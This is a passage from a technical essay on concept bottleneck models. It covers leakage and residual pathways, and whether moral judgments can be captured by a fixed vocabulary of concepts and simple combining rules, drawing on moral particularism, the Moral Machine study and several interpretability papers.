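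They also examined what causes leakage. It was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the vocabulary was incomplete, and in 7 of 9 when the label predictor was too simple for the task. It also increased when training put little weight on concept accuracy, or when concept values could take a wider range than the yes-or-no annotations required. Putting more weight on concept accuracy reduced leakage from an incomplete vocabulary but generally did not eliminate it.

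All these measures need true concept values. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models and found that 72 used the bird photographs, whose annotations are noisy, partly missing and partly subjective. If an annotator overlooks a crest that the detector correctly reports, the detector's value may carry more information about the species than the annotation does, and the measures would count this as leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues built a program that generates pictures of fictional robots, with body parts as concepts and a known rule for the label. With such data, a researcher can leave out a concept that the label depends on and check where its information turns up.

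Eight of the ten datasets that Skirzyński and colleagues found to be most widely used contain subjective concepts. For a concept such as "unfair", people may not agree on a true value to compare with the detector's output.

### Why a standard model may have no bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the way these models are trained, which rewards a concept value for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, the concept value for "lie" could encode the entire story and still predict lies perfectly.

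Their remedy is to make each value predictable from its true concept alone. Training maximises

log p(y | z) + β · Σ log p(c_j | z_j) − γ · Σ D_j,

where z_j is the internal value for concept c_j, and D_j measures how far the value computed from the input is from a value computed only from the true concept. For yes-or-no concepts, D_j becomes a squared distance from a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training therefore pulls fraud and bluffs towards the same value for "lie". The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, which would swamp a difference of 0.01.

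To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some facts out of the vocabulary. They trained small networks to recover the omitted facts from the concept values, and measured how much more these values reduced uncertainty about the facts than the true concepts did. In both datasets below, the label was the shape of an object, which the named concepts barely predict.

| Model | MPI3D: uncertainty removed | MPI3D: accuracy | Shapes3D: uncertainty removed | Shapes3D: accuracy |
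|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% |
| With weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% |
| With medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| With strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The standard bottleneck was almost perfectly accurate, although its concepts support an accuracy of only 25% to 30%, so nearly all of its success depended on leakage. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider the penalised models worse for their lower accuracy, because concept accuracy stayed about the same and the predictions relied less on omitted facts.

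A leakage test that looks for particular omitted facts can miss leakage of the label itself, as the weak penalty on Shapes3D shows. The concept values removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted facts, the colours of the wall and floor. Yet accuracy was still 100%, so the concept values carried enough information to name every shape.

Leakage was harder to remove from photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty reduced the figure for omitted facts only from 18.5% to 17.6%. On the bird photographs, it lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%.

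Even clean concept values do not show that the label depends on them, since a residual such as B can supply the whole verdict.

### When the residual repeats the concepts

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, studied three ways to stop a residual from duplicating the named concepts. The first transforms the concept and residual activations in each training batch to remove correlations among them. The second penalises correlation between concepts and residual, and the third minimises an estimated upper bound on their mutual information. To isolate the problem, they gave the label predictor the true concept values during training, so that it could not learn to exploit extra information in the predicted ones.

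Removing correlation may not be enough, as the lying example shows. Let ℓ be +1 for a lie and −1 for a truthful act, and let v be +1 for "wrong" and −1 for "permissible". The average of v · ℓ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the residual

r = v − 0.8ℓ

has no correlation with ℓ. Its values are +0.2 for a lie outside a game, −0.2 for a truthful act outside a game, −1.8 for a lie in a game, and +1.8 for a truthful act in a game. All four differ, so the residual reveals both the verdict and whether someone lied. A penalty on mutual information would detect the duplication, but a penalty on correlation would not.

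Complete independence can also be the wrong goal. People presumably lie more often in bluffing games than elsewhere, so a residual that contained only G would correlate with L even without leakage, and all three methods would try to remove that correlation. The interconcept score of Parisini and colleagues subtracts the true relationship between two concepts, but that relationship can't be calculated for an unnamed residual because it has no annotated counterpart.

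Zabounidis and colleagues think interventions are a more reliable test for leakage than correlation or mutual information. They propose three interventions, which supply the correct concepts, concepts from a randomly chosen input, or a random residual. One of their datasets has 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five, with the groups as the named concepts. We can work out the accuracy of two idealised models under each intervention.

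| What the residual contains | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the five members of the group it is | 100% | 5% | 20% |
| The object itself, with the concepts ignored | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The two models differ in accuracy only when they are given random concepts instead of correct ones. With random concepts, the first model is right only when the other input happens to belong to the same group, which is one time in 20. The second model is unaffected because its residual duplicates the concepts and its label predictor works without them.

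### Whether some leakage is benign

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete vocabulary cannot be accurate. He therefore wants the missing information to enter the model in a form that leaves concept interventions effective, and calls this benign leakage. (He counts residual pathways as leakage too.)

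His definition divides the internal representation of each concept into a part C̄_i, which a person overwrites in an intervention, and a remainder R_i. With R for all the remainders together, X for the input, C for the true concepts and Y for the label, leakage is benign if

- sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), and
- localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. In words, the remainder supplies everything relevant that the vocabulary lacks, and the part a person can overwrite contains what its concept contributes to the label.

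The second decimal in the value for "lie" is a problem because an intervention overwrites it along with the rest of the value. We can calculate both quantities for a model with a separate residual. Residual A is again zero outside games and corrects the verdict inside them.

| Residual | Sufficiency (target 0.47) | Localisation (target 0.53) |
|---|---|---|
| Only G | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| A, the correction | 0.47 | 0.90 |
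| B, the full verdict | 0.47 | 0 |

B fails localisation, as it should, because L adds no information once we have the full verdict. But the residual containing only G, which seems ideal, also fails because it overshoots the target. L is barely informative about the verdict until we know whether the act is part of a game, so adding G makes L more informative. Holism of reasons creates this kind of dependence, so for moral concepts it may be better to require that localisation be at least as high as the target.

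To obtain benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss much like the one in Res-SCBM. If interventions change only the concept part, the lowest value this loss can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C),

so minimising it maximises the information that the remainder adds.

This ensures sufficiency but not localisation, because all three residuals in the table, including B, reduce the loss to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training should still avoid solutions like B because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. Using a concept value that is already correct should be simpler than learning to encode the same concept again elsewhere. His experiments offer some support for this hypothesis.

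The main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 concepts and 500 free units. With the extra loss, the model with free units was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck. The two models detected the named concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts raised the accuracy of the model with free units only when the extra loss was used.

He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the model with free units shared 4.31 of the five with the strict bottleneck, while two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.45. When the model with free units was trained without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the model trained with the extra loss should not count as interpretable if the strict bottleneck does.

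The overlap is good evidence that the two models use the named concepts in similar ways, but weaker evidence of how much the free units matter. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the strict bottleneck had no free units to raise its accuracy. Switching off the free units would show how many predictions depend on them.

Parisini and colleagues argue for strictness with a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept records this, so training may encode clues about it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor then can't check the reasoning, and correcting the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task does not suit a concept-based model if no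 classifier can do it from the true concepts and nobody can annotate more of them.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model would explain no more than a leaky one and would be much less accurate. He adds that with an incomplete vocabulary, even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions. That doesn't seem right for a strict bottleneck, whose output depends only on the concept values it displays. Those values fully explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong, though they cannot fully explain the correct answer. The strict model is therefore still the right one for testing a list of moral concepts.

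The two camps also disagree about how much it proves when corrections improve a model's predictions. In a concept embedding model, a correction selects one of a concept's two vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that, in two of five datasets, the vector for the true concept value contained more information about the label than the other vector did. A correction may therefore help partly because the selected vector reveals the label. This objection does not apply to the experiment with 500 free units, where a correction changes only the named concept's value.

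The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding an unnamed variable for relevant information outside the vocabulary, while limiting each named variable to information about its own concept. Espinosa Zarlenga's model with free units is already close to that. The remaining dispute is whether a model may also store extra information inside the representation of a named concept, where a user has no reason to look for it.

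### What a small residual can hide

For a moral classifier, a small residual is therefore weak evidence of a good vocabulary, because unnamed considerations may have ended up in the values for "harm" or "fairness" instead. The classifier that encodes its verdict in the second decimal of a concept value has no residual, so its Sidechannel Independence Score is 1, yet it relies on leakage for its verdict on every game.

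Efforts to shrink the residual might encourage leakage. An incomplete vocabulary nearly always increased leakage in the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, and penalizing the residual would further favor models that encode the missing information in the concept values.

Suppose two acts do equal harm, but the second also betrays a confidence. A classifier without "betrayal" in its vocabulary might give them harm values of 0.64 and 0.72 and permit only the first. Its explanation would be that the second act was more harmful. The higher value could equally come from something morally irrelevant, such as the narrator's indignant tone. Espinosa Zarlenga sets such shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks, but an auditor of moral judgments would have to rule them out.

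One check is to round the soft values to 0 or 1 and count the verdicts that change. In the lying example, a label predictor that treats 0 and 1 like the nearest values from training would change 10% of its verdicts, all in games. With real detectors, rounding would also change some verdicts by removing legitimate uncertainty, because 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1. The test described earlier, which fits the best rule to concept values supplied by people, avoids this problem and works no matter where the original model stored the missing information.

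## When the concepts suffice but the rule for combining them does not

The outcome of that test depends on which rules are considered when choosing the best one. Suppose people supply correct values for both L (a lie) and G (a game) in the lying-in-a-game example. The vocabulary is then complete, but a label predictor that adds up weighted concept values still gives the wrong verdict on some acts. A residual pathway can correct those verdicts without containing any consideration missing from the vocabulary.

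### Why no set of weights fits all four cases

Code each feature as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear rule computes a score

s = b + w_L · L + w_G · G

and labels the act wrong if s is positive. To match all four verdicts, s must be positive for a lie outside a game and for a truthful act inside one, and must not be positive for the other two cases. But the two scores that must be positive add up to 2b + w_L + w_G, and so do the two that must not be. No choice of weights can satisfy both demands.

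A linear rule can classify any three of the four combinations of L and G correctly, so the most accurate one misclassifies one of the two rare combinations. The rule "wrong if L + G > ½" labels every lie and every act in a game as wrong. Its only errors are the bluffs, which make up 5% of cases, so it is 95% accurate. If we allow only linear rules, the completeness score of L and G is (0.95 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

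Now add an interaction, which is a term that multiplies two concept values:

s = L + G − 2LG.

This equals 1 for both wrong acts and 0 for both permissible ones, so the score rises to 1. The final gain of 0.1 requires no new concept, because anyone who knows L and G can work out their product.

The gap can be much larger than a tenth. If games made up half of all cases, each of the four combinations would account for a quarter, and the best linear rule would be right only 75% of the time. Its completeness score would be 0.50, even though the same two concepts would still be sufficient.

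Yeh and colleagues allow the map g in their score to be either a neural network or a linear projection. If the layers above g are also linear, this choice alone decides whether L and G score 1 or 0.90. Their experiments used a two-layer network, which can compute the product itself, so a perfect score from it does not mean that a simple rule over the concepts exists.

### A residual made of combinations

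Debot and Marra describe how a residual works around the problem, using an example with two concepts and a label that is their exclusive-or. The residual can learn one unit for "the first without the second" and another for "the second without the first", so the linear layer only has to add them. In the lying example, these units would represent a lie outside a game and a truthful act inside one. A single unit for "lie in a game" would also work, since it supplies the product LG.

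None of these units adds information beyond L and G, so Havasi and colleagues' information-based completeness score is 1, even though the model needs its residual to judge bluffs correctly.

Making the residual independent of the concepts, as Zabounidis and colleagues tried to do, would be harmful here. L and G already determine the verdict, so a residual independent of them would be only noise, and accuracy would stay at 95%. Debot and Marra make this objection more generally, for models that use the residual to make up for a simple label predictor.

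An engineer can find out which kind of residual a model has by grouping test cases that share exactly the same true concept values. If cases in the same group have different verdicts, either a concept is missing or the judges disagree. If every group has a single verdict, the concepts suffice for those cases, and the residual can only be supplying combinations of concepts or correcting detector errors.

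### Adding two handwritten digits

Debot and Marra tested this on MNIST-Addition, where the input is two pictures of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The named concepts record which digit is in each picture, so they fully determine the sum. The models passed each concept to the label predictor only as present or absent, so decimal values could not carry extra information.

Models whose label predictor is linear when the residual is off did badly. They were either very accurate but completely dependent on the residual, as measured by the Sidechannel Independence Score, or completely independent of it but very inaccurate.

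Each possible sum was a separate yes-or-no output, so the argument about lies and games applies again. For example, the score for "the sum is 9" must be positive for the pairs (0, 9) and (1, 8) but not for (0, 8) and (1, 9). Both sets of pairs contain a 0 and a 1 in the first picture and an 8 and a 9 in the second, so their scores have the same total, which is impossible if only the first set's scores are positive. The same conflict arises for every sum except 0 and 18, which only one pair of digits can produce.

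The failure is partly due to this format. If the model instead output the sum with the highest score, a linear layer could add perfectly. For digits a and b, it could give each candidate sum t the score t(a + b) − t²/2, which is highest when t = a + b. This change would not help a moral classifier that answers "permissible" or "wrong", because with only two labels, choosing the higher score is the same as checking whether one weighted sum is positive.

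One of the models, the Concept Memory Reasoner, learns a list of logic rules, and its residual is used only to select which rule to apply. With the residual off, the model applies every rule and outputs yes if any rule does. It could have represented addition this way, but it did not learn suitable rules. Debot and Marra then gave it rules from decision trees fitted to the true concepts and labels, and let it learn three more. Accuracy and independence from the residual became nearly perfect without adding any concepts.

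The sum 9 needs the longest list of rules, one for each of the ten pairs that produce it. All the sums together need 100 rules. A person can read such a list, but it is an addition table and does not state a general rule for adding.

### Readable concepts and readable rules

Debot and Marra distinguish two ways in which a model can be interpretable. Its predictions may depend only on units that people understand, or it may combine its units using a function that people can follow, such as a linear layer, a set of logic rules or a small decision tree. A linear layer that reads the answer from one unnamed unit is easy to follow but uses a unit nobody understands. When a neural network receives only named concepts, people understand its inputs but can't follow how it combines them.

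Reducing a model's reliance on its residual can make its rule for combining concepts harder to read. To reach the same accuracy on a task like addition, a model with a simple label predictor must rely more on its residual than a model whose label predictor is a neural network. With the penalty on residual use, models with neural network predictors added accurately from the concepts alone. But these models replace the residual, an unnamed input, with a neural network's rule, which nobody can read.

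Another model, the Deep Concept Reasoner, generates a new logic rule for each input. Debot and Marra imagine a case in which all five concepts are present and the rule requires all five. A rule requiring only two of them, or none, would have given the same answer. The user can read the rule but can't tell why the model generated that one instead of the others, and most of the judgment may happen in that step.

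### Reasons that change direction

Levine observes in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* that philosophers usually look for concepts with a constant moral significance. A complicated case of adultery may involve deceit, promise-breaking, pleasure and love. We may not know how to judge the whole case, but we think we know whether each feature counts for or against the act. A linear label predictor builds in the same assumption, because it gives each concept one weight, so the concept always counts in the same direction.

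Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, rejects that assumption. According to his holism of reasons, a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. McNaughton and Rawling point out in *Contours of the Practical Landscape* that cold weather is usually a reason to wear a coat, but may be a reason not to for someone trying to impress hosts in Moscow. Dancy himself, in *Moral Reasons* (1993), gives the example of children's games in which lying is part of the fun.

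McNaughton and Rawling use these games to show that a lie may not count against an act at all. The lying example goes further, because the lie counts in the act's favour and honesty is wrong. This difference matters for a label predictor because if honest players also did nothing wrong, a lie outside a game would be the only wrong act, and the linear rule "wrong if L − G > ½" would always be correct.

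But this rule treats the game as a reason for the act that outweighs the lie. Holists would say that the game stops the lie from counting against the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction using a remark that is both funny and offensive. On one reading, the humour is no reason at all to make the remark, rather than a reason that is outweighed.

This difference appears in the verdicts once a second feature can stop mattering under a condition of its own. Suppose breaking a promise is wrong unless the other person has released the speaker from it, and honest players do nothing wrong just by being honest.

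| Act | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A lie outside a game, from someone released from a promise but keeping it anyway | wrong |
| A truthful act in a game that breaks a promise, without release | wrong |
| A lie in a game, with no broken promise and no release | permissible |
| A truthful act outside a game that breaks a promise, after release | permissible |

Lie, game, broken promise and release each occur once among the wrong acts and once among the permissible ones. Any linear rule therefore gives the two wrong acts the same total score as the two permissible ones, so it must get at least one verdict wrong. Release has to count in favour of breaking the promise, but in a linear rule it then also counts in favour of the unrelated lie. A residual may therefore be capturing how the concepts interact, even in a domain where no reason ever switches between counting for and against an act.

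### Writing the exceptions into the rule

Holism seems to threaten moral principles. A review of Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) sets out the argument that if the same consideration sometimes favours lying and sometimes disfavours it, nobody could establish the principle that lying is wrong.

That leaves room for other principles. Väyrynen and, separately, McKeever and Ridge replied that it may be possible to codify how reasons, and whatever switches them on and off, behave. (McKeever and Ridge also wrote the Stanford entry that reports the exchange.) They suggest that Kant accepted something like this, namely that advancing someone's happiness counts in an act's favour when the categorical imperative allows it, and otherwise does not count at all.

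In the formula for the lying example, s = L + G − 2LG, adding a lie changes s by 1 − 2G, which is +1 outside a game and −1 inside one. The effect of a lie can therefore reverse with context, as holism claims, and still follow a short formula. So holism alone is not enough to show that moral judgment can't be codified.

Dancy replies that even if holism is compatible with true principles, it would make them "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge think this depends on what moral properties are. If being good just is being a pleasure that is not malicious, then it is no accident that pleasures are good unless they are malicious. A similar doubt applies to a fitted interaction term, which can match every verdict in the data without explaining why games make a difference.

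Other philosophers hedge a principle instead of listing its exceptions. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as saying that if an act is a lie "and that's it", then it is wrong. The added words mean that no other principle supersedes this one in that case. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong under privileged conditions. A game in which deception is part of the fun, for example, does not meet those conditions, and they argue that the principle loses its point there.

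Hedges keep principles short, but a label predictor cannot apply a hedged principle until someone specifies how to recognise when the hedge holds. If the hedge stands for a finite list of exceptions, engineers can replace it with interaction terms. But if recognising an exception takes judgment that nobody can spell out, the hedge only shows where the model would need a residual pathway.

McNaughton and Rawling accept that lying does not always count against an act, but argue that when it does, the act also fits a description that always counts against it, such as harming an innocent person or breaching fidelity. If the vocabulary included "breach of fidelity", a linear rule might work again. The concept detector would then have to distinguish bluffs from breaches of fidelity, so the detector would handle the interaction between lying and its context instead of the rule.

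### Whether the exceptions run out

Particularists reply that nobody can finish the list of exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the view to the observation that exceptions to principles are common and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. For example, bluffing at cards is fine, but not against a child who doesn't know about bluffing, unless the child asked to learn the game by being fooled. Each exception adds a concept that interacts with all the earlier ones.

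With a fixed vocabulary, however, the list of exceptions is finite. If each of n concepts is either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible cases, and a formula with 2ⁿ coefficients, one for each set of concepts, can reproduce any assignment of verdicts to them. For L and G, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, 1 for L, 1 for G and −2 for the pair. So if the exceptions really are endless, new cases must keep requiring new concepts. In that case the original concepts were not sufficient, and adding interactions among them would not help.

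On Holton's view, which the Stanford entry calls principled particularism, a principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. McKeever and Ridge reject this view, according to a review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They argue that a wise person can reliably judge new cases only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of others can switch them on or off in regular ways. Critics reply that this overestimates how reliable even wise people are. The dispute is therefore partly about how well the best human judges do on unfamiliar cases, which the philosophers do not settle with data.

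Dancy's holism seems to put no limit on what may matter. He admits that there appears to be no difference, on this view, between damage to someone's health and the number of leaves on a tree. McKeever and Ridge make a similar point about the colour of shoelaces in *Turning on Default Reasons*. Dancy's solution is the default reason, a consideration that counts unless something prevents it.

A linear weight differs from a default of this kind because it mostly reflects how often the concept counts toward each verdict. If half of all cases were games, a lie would on average make no difference to the verdict, and its fitted weight would be close to zero. Its default status would presumably not change. Dancy himself denies that lies differ from leaves only in mattering more often.

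Selim Berker raises a problem for anyone who says that no finite formula takes us from reasons to verdicts. Particularists explain a reason as something that counts in favour of an act. Berker argues that "counts in favour" becomes hard to understand if nothing general can be said about how reasons combine. In the lying example, the phrase has a clear meaning because we can calculate 1 − 2G. A particularist who denies that there is any such formula needs to explain the phrase in some other way.

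### How long the rule can get

Even a finite rule may be too long for anyone to use. The table shows how fast the number of cases grows.

| Named concepts | Weights in a linear rule | Possible pairs | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |

Thirty concepts would be a modest moral vocabulary, but if each can be present or absent, reading one case for every combination would take 34 years at one case per second. If interactions between pairs were enough, the rule would have 435 interaction terms, which is long but manageable. Exceptions to exceptions need terms with three or more concepts, and there are 4,060 possible sets of three.

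Some complicated patterns have short descriptions. "An act is wrong if an odd number of these thirty features is present" is one sentence, but a list of the combinations that make an act wrong would have more than 500 million entries. The length of a description therefore depends on which kinds of rule we allow, and a pattern that needs a very long set of logic rules may be short to state in another form. Most ways of assigning verdicts to the 2ⁿ combinations of n features have no short description in any form, because there are far more assignments than short descriptions. The later discussion of uncodifiability covers whether a rule too long to survey still counts as a code.

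Long rules also make the grouping test less reliable. A set of 10,000 moral cases covers fewer than one in 100,000 of the combinations that thirty concepts allow. Ordinary acts may cluster in a few common combinations, but an unusual act will often be the only case in the data with its combination. A group with one member can't contain conflicting verdicts, so the vocabulary will look sufficient for the cases on which a moral code is most likely to fail.

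## Turning the residual into further named concepts

When acts with identical named concepts receive different verdicts, the vocabulary may lack a concept that matters, and the residual pathway is a sensible place to look. An engineer can study what the pathway has learned, name it, and add the name to the vocabulary. Researchers have automated this search on images and short texts. In studies of moral judgment, they have mostly done it by hand, using ordinary statistical models instead of bottlenecks.

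### Matching unnamed vectors to words

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts with a post-hoc bottleneck built on CLIP and a base list of words, partly general-purpose and partly drawn from ConceptNet. A longer candidate list holds nouns and adjectives from a collection of annotated scenes. Shang and colleagues avoid long phrases so that each concept is simple enough to combine with others.

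The method then adds concepts one at a time.

1. Add D unnamed vectors with random starting values. A picture's coordinates along them become D unnamed concept values.
2. Train on each batch of pictures in two passes. The first pass adjusts the label predictor using only the named concepts. The second pass freezes that predictor and adjusts the unnamed vectors and their weights to supply what the named concepts miss.
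3. Delete one unnamed vector and add a new vector **v** to the named part. It starts at the average of the base words' vectors, plus some noise.
4. Train **v** to improve the named part's predictions while staying close to a few candidate words.
5. Retrain the remaining unnamed vectors, then return to step 3 until none are left.

To keep **v** close to real words, the training objective includes the penalty

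1 − (average cosine similarity between **v** and its M nearest candidates).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Shang and colleagues chose M = 5. When the penalty had too little weight, the match to words was little better than a random choice. When it had too much weight, **v** converged on words that improved accuracy less.

In Shang and colleagues' equations, the words come from a separate search, which is slightly different from converting the unnamed vectors into words, as they describe it. The new vector does not start from the unnamed vector it replaces, and the pass that trains it does not use the unnamed vectors. The unnamed vectors indicate how much accuracy a handful of further concepts could add.

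The following table compares the base words, the enlarged list and a linear classifier that has access to the whole embedding.

| Pictures | Base words | Enlarged list | Linear classifier | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% | 75% |
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 70% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 49.2% | 70% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 67% |
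| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 35% |
| Bird species | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% | 21% |

Shang and colleagues suspect that common words cannot capture the fine differences between bird species, and suggest using a specialised candidate list for such tasks. On CIFAR-100, 372 base words and 15 discovered concepts gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the linear classifier and 66.8% for the post-hoc hybrid.

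Among the discovered concepts, "rough" helped distinguish hawthorn fruit from peaches, and "nectar" helped distinguish honeybees from dragonflies. Photographs rarely show nectar, so the "nectar" vector may respond to the flowers that often surround honeybees. If so, the model might misclassify a bee on a windowsill.

Simple words might not be enough for a moral classifier. In the lying-in-a-game example, a linear rule needs "lie in a game" as well as "lie" and "game" to get every case right, and Shang and colleagues try to keep such compounds off the list.

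### Adding concepts where a model and its bottleneck disagree

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a small concept vocabulary by imitating an existing black-box classifier, called the teacher. It draws candidates from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of thousands of unnamed concepts, adds one concept to the new bottleneck per round, and names the concepts last.

In each round, a least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far, which leaves an error R for every input. The method takes the inputs with the largest errors and looks for parts of them (patches of a picture, or words) that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck. It shortlists concepts that are active in those parts and adds the one with the highest score

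s_j = ‖**c**_jᵀ R‖ / ‖**c**_j‖,

where **c**_j lists concept j's activation on every input. On photographs of ten kinds of object, round 11 added a concept for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws. Round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

This score would miss "game" in the lying example. If "wrong" is coded as +1 and "permissible" as −1, then once L is in the vocabulary, the error is −1.8 for a lie in a game and +1.8 for a truthful act in a game. These two cases are equally common, so the errors cancel and "game" scores zero. A dictionary feature for "lie in a game" would score well above zero, but the dictionary may not contain one.

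On average across six image datasets, the final bottleneck had 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the same dictionary. On news articles, 94 concepts did as well as 31,477, and on sentences from medical abstracts, 100 did slightly better than 25,893. In both text tasks, the bottleneck's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the teacher's.

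Close agreement between the bottleneck and the teacher on individual cases would be better evidence that the vocabulary captures what the teacher does. The last training step uses the true labels instead of the teacher's outputs, so the bottleneck can diverge from the teacher and even outperform it.

Stammer and colleagues warn that the method selects concepts because they reduce disagreement with the teacher. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it, though they expect shortcuts to be easier to spot in a short list of concepts. Suppose a moral classifier labels acts as wrong when their narrators sound indignant. A faithful vocabulary would then include the narrator's tone, and a person would have to notice that it does not belong. The method also cannot find a concept that the dictionary lacks, even if the teacher relies on it.

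### Finding missing features in Moral Machine decisions

A literature search found no residual bottleneck trained on moral verdicts, though one may exist. The closest substitute comes from psychology. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) compared a readable model of moral choices with a neural network and used the differences to propose new features.

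Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. They used 15.2 million decisions about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, made up of twenty types of character such as girls, old women, criminals and dogs. The readable model gives each group the value

v = Σ uᵢ lᵢ + Σ λₘ fₘ,

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i and uᵢ is the worth of one such character. Each fₘ is 1 if a certain principle applies to the group and 0 if it does not, and λₘ is the principle's weight. There were two principles at first. A group lost value if the car had to swerve to save it, and if its members were crossing illegally. The higher a group's value compared with the other's, the more likely the model thinks people are to save it. The neural network received the same facts about each dilemma but could combine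 them in any way.

One might look for missing features in the dilemmas where the readable model's predictions are furthest from people's answers. Agrawal and colleagues found that these were often flukes. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 participants killed four people to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. If the answers are y = f(x) + ε, with noise of variance σ², the expected squared difference between them and a model m is

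E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + σ².

The noise term stays the same size even as the readable model improves. Comparing the readable model with the network replaces that term with terms for the network's own errors, which shrink as the dataset grows. The cases that the readable model gets wrong and the network gets right are therefore a better guide to what the readable model lacks.

The largest differences involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one such dilemma, the readable model predicted that 70% of people would kill the human. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. In the readable model, the combined penalties for swerving and crossing illegally outweighed the human's greater worth. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

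The next group of errors suggested a preference for the young over the old. This contrast and the earlier one were among six that the experiment's designers had built in, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four: more against fewer, male against female, fit against fat, and high against low status. Later rounds added contrasts for pregnant women and doctors, and then combinations of two or three features.

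| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Share of AUC gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.756 | 0.814 | 0% |
| With the six contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 | 47% |
| With further contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 | 58% |
| With pairs of features | 0.764 | 0.829 | 79% |
| With triples of features | 0.768 | 0.830 | 84% |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 | 100% |

(AUC is the same measure as AUROC.) The new features closed the whole gap in accuracy, but the starting model, with a value for each character and two principles, was already only 1.2 percentage points behind the network.

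None of the new features added information that the starting model lacked. The inputs fully specify each dilemma, so "humans against animals" is a new name for a combination of characters already in them. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the network the six contrasts as extra inputs, the additions made almost no difference once there was enough data. The study is therefore good evidence that people can find and name missing interactions, but it does not test whether they can find a consideration that the inputs leave out.

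The researchers recruited 2,086 new participants for three preregistered experiments that tested some of the discoveries. In one experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. In another, the researchers predicted that participants would penalise children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. The results of the third experiment, on pedestrians whose right to cross was unclear, matched all eight predictions.

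Agrawal and colleagues call the finding about children "age of responsibility" and suggest that people excuse children for not knowing they are doing wrong. The experiment is stronger evidence for the pattern than for the explanation behind the name, since people might also have blamed the adult for leading the child into the road.

### Features in preferences between chatbot replies

The Moral Machine's designers chose its list of characters in advance, but a search in ordinary text has no such list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies seven datasets in which people chose the better of two replies. The replies came from Reddit users in one dataset and from a chatbot in the rest. The choices are not moral verdicts, but some concern refusals, abortion or requests for illegal help.

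The researchers took the difference between the embeddings of the two replies in each pair and trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. The autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active at a time. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature had a large value. The researchers then predicted people's choices from the features.

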